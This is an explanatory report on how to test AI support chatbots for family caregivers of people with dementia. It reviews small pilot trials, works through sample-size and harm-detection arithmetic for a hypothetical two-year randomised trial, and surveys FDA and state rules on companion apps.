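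If the score proved accurate, a clinic might notice rising burden between appointments without sending another questionnaire. But the score includes caregivers' answers to questions BOTANIC takes from the Zarit scale, so it would partly agree with that scale even if the language analysis added nothing. Also, with only 20 people, a correlation of 0.6 would have a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the score could be nearly useless or very good. BOTANIC also gives sympathetic replies and links to services, but without a control group the study can't show whether these reduce burden.

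### Planned and current trials

Two registered studies at the University of Michigan are testing chatbots with caregivers. One, listed on DecenTrialz as *Supporting Care Partners' Well-Being With Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*, tests an AI therapy app called Earkick. The other is listed as *Feasibility and Acceptability of an LLM-based Chatbot for Family Caregivers*. *A Mobile Self-Assessment and Referral Platform for Family Caregivers* (Falzarano, Greenfield and colleagues, 2026) describes CarePair, an app that isn't a chatbot but uses machine learning to match caregivers with articles and local services, which a chatbot could also do.

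| Study | Participants | Design | Main outcomes | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earkick (NCT07145723) | 30 dementia caregivers with high scores on the 12-question Zarit scale | Caregivers use the app; study runs September 2025 to August 2026 | Feasibility and acceptability | Recruiting in October 2025 |
| Language-model chatbot (NCT07280650) | 60 family caregivers | Caregivers use the chatbot | Feasibility and acceptability | Not yet recruiting |
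| CarePair (NCT06418971) | 80 dementia caregivers | Randomised; six weeks of CarePair or a folder of articles | Feasibility and acceptability; also stress, depression, anxiety and confidence | 44 enrolled by February 2026; data collection due to end in August 2026 |

CarePair's control group is unusually well chosen because its members log in as often as the CarePair group and read mostly the same articles, but the articles aren't matched to their needs. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the matching and the app's other features, not from the reading or the routine of logging in.

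These studies can show whether caregivers will join, keep using a tool and tolerate the questionnaires, which researchers need to know before they pay for a larger trial. They are too small to show whether the tools reduce burden or depression. A trial needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the average reduction in burden of 0.26 SD that Liang and colleagues found, and about 800 in each group for the 0.14 SD they found for self-guided programmes.

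A small trial can also exaggerate a benefit. With 40 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.45 SD to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is 0.26 SD, any significant result in the tool's favour will be an overestimate. Falzarano and colleagues say CarePair's pilot isn't large enough to detect meaningful differences in outcomes, and they plan to use it to decide whether a full trial is worthwhile.

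Larger trials with caregivers are feasible. Healthcare in Europe reports that 496 dementia caregivers in England took part in a trial of eight online therapy sessions with written feedback from health service support workers. Half got the therapy plus usual care, and the rest got usual care alone. Syfrah (2026) lists a planned 500-participant study of a machine-learning tool to help caregivers manage difficult behaviour. The study was not yet recruiting.

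There may be more studies of chatbots than these examples suggest. *Evolution of Chatbots as an Educational and Supportive Digital Intervention* (Rathnayake, 2026) is a plan for a review of chatbots for dementia caregivers, with submission expected in January 2027. It mentions others from Peru, Germany and Spain, but describes the evidence on effectiveness as limited.

### How caregivers differ from other users

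Caregivers have little free time. Some people in the CareHeroes pilot told interviewers that they wished they had used the app more but couldn't fit it into the day. Caregivers with the heaviest burden may be the least able to use a tool or complete its questionnaires, so a trial could lose the people who are most important to study. Using a chatbot also takes time from other things, which for our caregiver means sleep.

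Her situation is also getting worse. In January, her husband may be safe alone for an hour. If a chatbot still relies on that detail in September, its advice on how she can get out of the house might put him in danger.

Bad advice can harm someone who never used the chatbot, such as our caregiver's husband if she gets a wrong answer about whether she can crush his tablets into his food. Cheng reports outcomes only for caregivers. Ramirez-Zohfeld and colleagues say further research must establish how their training affects the older adults themselves.

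Caregivers who use AI chatbots to help with caregiving may be less able than other chatbot users to catch mistakes. Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, surveyed 1,300 American caregivers between August and October 2025. Of the 487 who had used a chatbot, 25% had used one to help with caregiving. Compared with the other chatbot users, this group tended to have lower internet literacy and lower cognitive test scores. They also tended to help with more tasks and feel less certain about their role.

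Of those who had used AI for caregiving, 58% had looked for information and 34% for emotional support. That is only about 40 people, or 3% of all caregivers surveyed, though the share may have grown since. A trial that measures only mood would miss much of what caregivers want from these tools, such as correct answers about medicines and services.

Finally, a woman caring for a husband with dementia may reveal private information about him when she talks to a chatbot about her own life. She may mention his diagnosis, his incontinence, the time he hit her and their finances. He may no longer understand enough to consent to her sharing this. With BOTANIC, these details would pass through a messaging app and an OpenAI model. Removing names may not protect him, because a neighbour could recognise him from a few facts about his illness, age and family. If his dementia is still at an early stage,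 she or the researchers can ask him what he would mind her sharing later.

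## How should a long-term trial of support AI be designed?

None of the caregiver chatbot trials described so far is both large enough and long enough to show whether a year of use reduces burden. The hypothetical trial below could show that. Other designs are defensible, but each part of this one addresses a problem that limited earlier trials.

### Four kinds of support

The researchers recruit people who care for a relative with dementia at home and score at least 24 on the Zarit burden scale, so that they have room to improve. Some will qualify only because they filled in the questionnaire during a bad week, and their scores will fall without any help, but randomisation spreads these people evenly across the groups. Unlike the NYU trial, this one accepts caregivers with no relatives nearby.

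A computer randomly assigns each caregiver to one of four groups:

| Group | What caregivers get | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Whatever help they would normally have, including any chatbot they already use | Shows what would have happened without the offer |
| Support AI | A chatbot that listens, comforts and answers questions | Tests the kind of support many people already get from AI |
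| Support AI that steers users towards people | The same model, with instructions to help caregivers get support from relatives and local services | Tests whether a change in design can prevent displacement |
| Human peer support | A weekly phone call from a trained volunteer who used to be a caregiver | Tests whether AI does as well as a human alternative that a charity could afford |

If our caregiver told the steering chatbot she was exhausted, it might help her write a message asking her sister to come on Saturday, then ask the following week how her sister had replied. Because both AI groups use the same model, any difference between them should come from the steering. The volunteers phone instead of visiting because calls are easier to fit into a day, and few of BECCA's carers kept up the visits.

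Before the computer assigns anyone to a group, the researchers ask each caregiver whether she would rather confide in an AI or a person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial that began with a similar question. If AI helps only the people who wanted it, a group average will understate how much it helps them.

The main outcome is the Zarit score after 12 months, and the main comparison is support AI against usual care. The researchers also measure depression, loneliness, sleep, contact with named friends and relatives, and signs of dependence. They measure general wellbeing too, because symptoms can improve when wellbeing does not. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conversational AI reduced symptoms but did not significantly improve overall wellbeing. For the person with dementia, the researchers record falls, hospital stays and any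 move to a care home. They keep measuring the caregiver after such a move, which START did not do.

### When to measure, and when to take the chatbot away

Caregivers fill in the questionnaires at the start and after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Many existing trials stop at about one month, so the one-month results can be compared with theirs. By three months, much of the novelty should have worn off. The six-month scores are the last ones before some caregivers lose access to the chatbot. A benefit that takes as long to appear as the NYU programme's effect on depression would show up at 12 months. The 24-month scores can reveal slow displacement or a benefit that fades.

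After the six-month questionnaire, a computer randomly assigns half of each AI group to keep the chatbot for the remaining 18 months and the other half to lose it. The researchers compare both halves with the usual-care group, as in the test of dependence described earlier. They also give everyone two short questionnaires, two weeks and two months after access ends, because distress that lasts a fortnight would be over by the next regular questionnaire at month 12.

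The split has to include caregivers who stopped using the chatbot in the second month. If the researchers split only the active users, they could not fairly compare those who kept the chatbot with the whole usual-care group.

Caregivers who lose this chatbot can switch to another. The two-week deactivation experiment blocked AI sites, but few people would accept that for 18 months. The researchers therefore ask everyone which AI tools they use and what for. If most people switch, the trial will have measured the loss of one product rather than the loss of AI support.

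### How many caregivers?

The number depends mainly on the smallest effect that the researchers want to be able to detect. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for comparing two groups. If d is the effect size in SDs, it becomes:

participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

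The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 174 people per group. An effect of 0.1 SD is a third as large, so detecting it takes nine times as many, or about 1,570 per group.

If 30% of people drop out, the researchers have to divide these numbers by 0.7, which raises 1,570 to about 2,240. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't correct any bias from dropout.

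Adjusting for baseline scores further reduces the sample size the trial needs. Caregivers who start with a heavy burden tend to still have one a year later, and the adjustment removes this predictable variation, which would otherwise obscure the chatbot's effect. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between baseline and follow-up scores, the adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − ρ². Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 across 20 trials, which cuts the sample by 25%. The correlation was weaker over longer gaps, and at 0.4 the reduction is only 16%.

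*Relieving distressed caregivers (ReDiCare study)*, the plan for a real trial, uses the same calculation. The trial was designed to detect a 3-point improvement on the CES-D depression scale, or 0.34 SD. With a correlation of 0.49, the adjustment reduced the total sample needed from 282 to 216.

The illustrative trial ends with six groups, because each AI group splits in two. This table shows the numbers for three target effects, with a correlation of 0.5 in the last two columns:

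| Effect to detect | Per group, no dropout | Per group, 30% dropout | Per group, 30% dropout, adjusted for baseline | Total for six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 249 | 187 | about 1,120 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 561 | 421 | about 2,520 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 2,240 | 1,680 | about 10,100 |

A target of 0.2 SD seems a reasonable compromise. It lies between the average effect of online caregiver programmes on burden and the smaller average for self-guided ones, 0.14 SD. If the true effect is 0.14 SD, a trial with 1,120 people has about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, and a trial with 2,520 people has about an even chance.

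The trial may need a larger sample than this calculation gives if people in the usual-care group also use chatbots. Suppose that using a chatbot for support reduces burden by 0.2 SD, and that 80% of the AI group and 30% of the usual-care group use one. The groups then differ by only 0.1 SD, so the trial needs four times as many people as it would to detect a difference of 0.2 SD. Researchers could run a small pilot to measure how common such use is before choosing a sample size.

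### Harms too rare for a trial to find

If 200 people use a chatbot and none has a suicidal crisis, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, when no cases occur, the highest rate that fits the data is 3 divided by the number of people. In the 2,520-person trial, about 1,680 caregivers get one of the chatbots. If none of them experiences a particular harm, that harm could still affect one user in 560, or nearly 1,800 in every million.

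Most serious harms also happen to people who don't use chatbots, so researchers have to compare rates. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 people in each group.

The company therefore has to monitor all its users while the trial runs. It can collect reports from users, relatives and doctors, and with consent researchers can link accounts to hospital records. But researchers can't tell from a count of cases alone what the chatbot caused. Releasing each new version to a random tenth of users first would partly solve this, because researchers could compare serious events in that tenth with those in the rest. The comparison would show whether the new version is more dangerous than the old one, but not whether either is more dangerous than no chatbot.

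Before the trial starts, the researchers should also write rules for stopping it. If a caregiver in any group reports suicidal thoughts, a clinician phones her the same day. If the chatbot gives advice that could kill someone, the researchers pause access until the company fixes the problem. An independent committee compares the groups as results come in and can end one group's treatment early.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the committee tested an ineffective chatbot after each of the five main measurements, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. Requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks reduces this risk. The committee should be especially reluctant to stop early because the chatbot seems to help, since a good result at three months is weak evidence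 of benefit in the second year. It should be willing to stop on weaker evidence if the chatbot seems to cause harm.

### The product will change before the trial ends

With a year to recruit people and two years to follow them, results would arrive more than three years after the first caregiver joined. By then the company will have replaced the model several times. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) raised this problem for health apps in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, arguing that trials often validate tools that are already out of date.

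Researchers could freeze one version for the whole trial, most easily by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. Every caregiver would then get the same chatbot, so the result would be easy to interpret. But it would apply to a product that few people still wanted, and caregivers might switch to newer chatbots during the trial. Freezing also preserves any faults the trial reveals, as Mohr and colleagues point out. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines, the researchers would have to change it despite the freeze.

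A trial can also study access to the product as the company updates it. A health service that pays for a chatbot gets the updates too, so this tests what it would be buying. However, the result doesn't apply to any single version. A harmful update in September could cancel out the benefit of one in March, and the trial would show no effect.

A company can measure the effect of one change by withholding it from a random group of users. For example, half the caregivers might go a year without a new memory feature. This tests the feature, but not whether the chatbot as a whole helps. The company also has to maintain two versions, and it can't ethically withhold a safety fix. Single features may have tiny effects, and detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,280 people per group, even if nobody drops out.

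A standing trial recruits participants continuously. Researchers add new versions as new groups, remove the worst ones, and keep the usual-care group throughout. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* describes a similar scheme for health apps, in which researchers keep comparing versions and remove inferior ones. Such a trial needs permanent funding. The researchers also have to compare each version with usual-care caregivers who joined at the same time, because usual care changes too. If they remove versions quickly, they will favour those that work quickly over those with a delayed benefit, like the NYU programme's.

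The quickest approach would be to find an early measure that predicts later outcomes, so that a developer could test each version for a month. The measure would have to predict which versions improve people's lives most in the long run, not just which people will do well, and researchers can establish that only by comparing several versions in long trials. Satisfaction and short-term mood look like poor candidates. Caregivers in the NYU trial were more satisfied than the control group long before they were less depressed, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier chatbots lifted mood briefly without improving emotional health over the month. A fall in contact with friends during the first weeks might be a better warning sign, but it would need the same testing. Even a good measure may stop predicting long-term outcomes once companies train their models to score well on it.

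The illustrative trial should probably test the product as it is updated, within limits that the researchers set in advance. Mohr and colleagues suggest testing the principle behind a tool instead of one version of it. Here the principle might be that an AI helps caregivers choose a problem, try something and report back. The company could change the model, the voice or the layout, but not the aim or the method, and the researchers would log every change. Response-level tests can show within a day whether a new model still follows the method. *IDEAS (Integrate, Design, Assess, and Share)*, a guide to developing digital health tools, also accepts changes during a trial but warns that dramatic ones can undermine the results.

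This only partly answers the objection, because a new model might follow the same method but be so much better at conversation that old results no longer apply to it. But human support also varies. Mohr and colleagues doubt that researchers ever hold a psychological treatment as constant as a drug, and clinicians rarely deliver it in ordinary practice the way it was delivered in the trial. Even so, caregiver trials have taught us a lot about which kinds of support work.

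### Is it fair to withhold or withdraw support?

Caregivers in the usual-care group keep all the support they would have had without the trial. Nobody knows whether two years with a chatbot would leave them better off, so it is fair to assign it at random. If strong evidence of a benefit appeared during the trial, random assignment would be harder to justify, and the committee would have to consider offering the chatbot to everyone.

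Taking the chatbot away is harder to justify, because the researchers suspect that losing it may hurt some people. The best argument for doing so is that companies already change and close these products, often with no one measuring the effects, and a planned withdrawal with clinicians on hand is a safer way to learn what those effects are.

Caregivers would have to know before they joined that half of the chatbot users would lose access. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a research agenda for emotional support AI, calls for warning and closure when a system changes or shuts down. In this trial, caregivers losing access might get two weeks' notice, a copy of any practical information they had stored, and help deciding whom to turn to instead. A clinician could restore access for someone in serious trouble, but the analysis would still count that person in the withdrawal group. However, some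 people will use the notice to find a replacement chatbot.

### Who holds the data?

Researchers need the company's logs to know how much each caregiver used the chatbot, at what hours and in which version, because people's memories of this are unreliable. They don't need to read the conversations for most purposes, but they do need some of the text to check whether the steering chatbot steered people. They could get it from caregivers who agree to share it, or use software that labels conversations without showing them to anyone.

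A contract should guarantee this access before the trial starts and prevent the company from blocking publication. Otherwise the company could hand over the logs only when the results looked good. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

Several of the trials described earlier involved people who worked for the product's maker or had founded a company to sell it. These people have a reason to prefer some analyses to others, though that doesn't make their results wrong. In the illustrative trial, a university team holds the data, and the statisticians don't know which group is which until they have finished the main analysis.

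Preregistration limits this freedom further. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish the main outcome, the date of the main comparison, the size of effect that would matter and their method for handling missing scores. They can't list future updates, but they can publish the rule for deciding which ones the trial allows. They should also say in advance what would count as a bad result, such as a certain loss of contact with friends. Otherwise they could easily explain that loss away if burden had fallen.

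### What regulators ask for

In the United States, no regulator currently requires a trial like this for general chatbots or companion apps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that companies intend to treat a medical condition. In November 2025, it asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical AI therapist for adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

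The committee's advice resembles the illustrative trial in several ways. Members wanted stronger comparisons than waiting lists, few restrictions on who could take part, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning. They also wanted companies to monitor overuse and changes in performance after updates. For versions sold without a prescription, they wanted long-term safety data and trials by independent investigators "over a substantial duration of time", according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Neither document gives a number of months.

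Speakers disagreed about how to test a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research thought this was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, wanted experts to monitor the conversations as models evolved, and wanted any new therapeutic strategy that emerged to be tested in a separate trial. Therabot's Nicholas Jacobson thought developers should do the continuous testing and the FDA should audit their methods.

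FDA (2026) followed the meeting in August with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper proposes testing devices first against benchmarks and then in clinical settings. It lists five options for the clinical stage, such as having clinicians judge the output or running the device in the background without affecting care. Only one of the five, a prospective study, would normally follow people over time. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. For long-term effects, that trade makes sense only if the monitoring includes a fair comparison group.

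The FDA's discussion paper doesn't set any requirements. The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by early November.

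Through its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, FDA lets a few companies offer patients unauthorised devices for conditions including depression and anxiety while the companies collect evidence. FDA suggests that applicants submit performance goals, a statistical plan and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, but doesn't mention a control group in its list. Applicants can ask FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, though the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that patients must still agree to take part after learning that the device is in a pilot.

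The first AI-led mental health service in the pilot is Limbic's Unpacked, which gives 20-minute therapy sessions by phone under clinicians' oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the service is for people with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65. Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and use, so the pilot could produce useful evidence about older people, though more about supervised therapy than about talking to an AI for company every night.

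State laws cover companion apps, which the FDA mostly does not. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to help. Most add protections for children. None of the duties it describes requires companies to study whether users end up better or worse off.

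Some states require companies to report data on crisis referrals. From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Oregon also requires crisis-referral data, according to *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, from the crisis charity Lines for Life. These counts are hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the app has more users or that it has become better at recognising a crisis, and the count doesn't show whether anyone rang the helpline.

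Colorado comes closest to regulating dependence and displacement. Its law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence or encouraging isolation when they talk to minors. Under rules the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026, the state would consider the quality of a company's testing and monitoring when judging whether the company has complied. A company could probably meet that standard by testing its chatbot's replies, without checking whether teenagers who use it see less of their friends.
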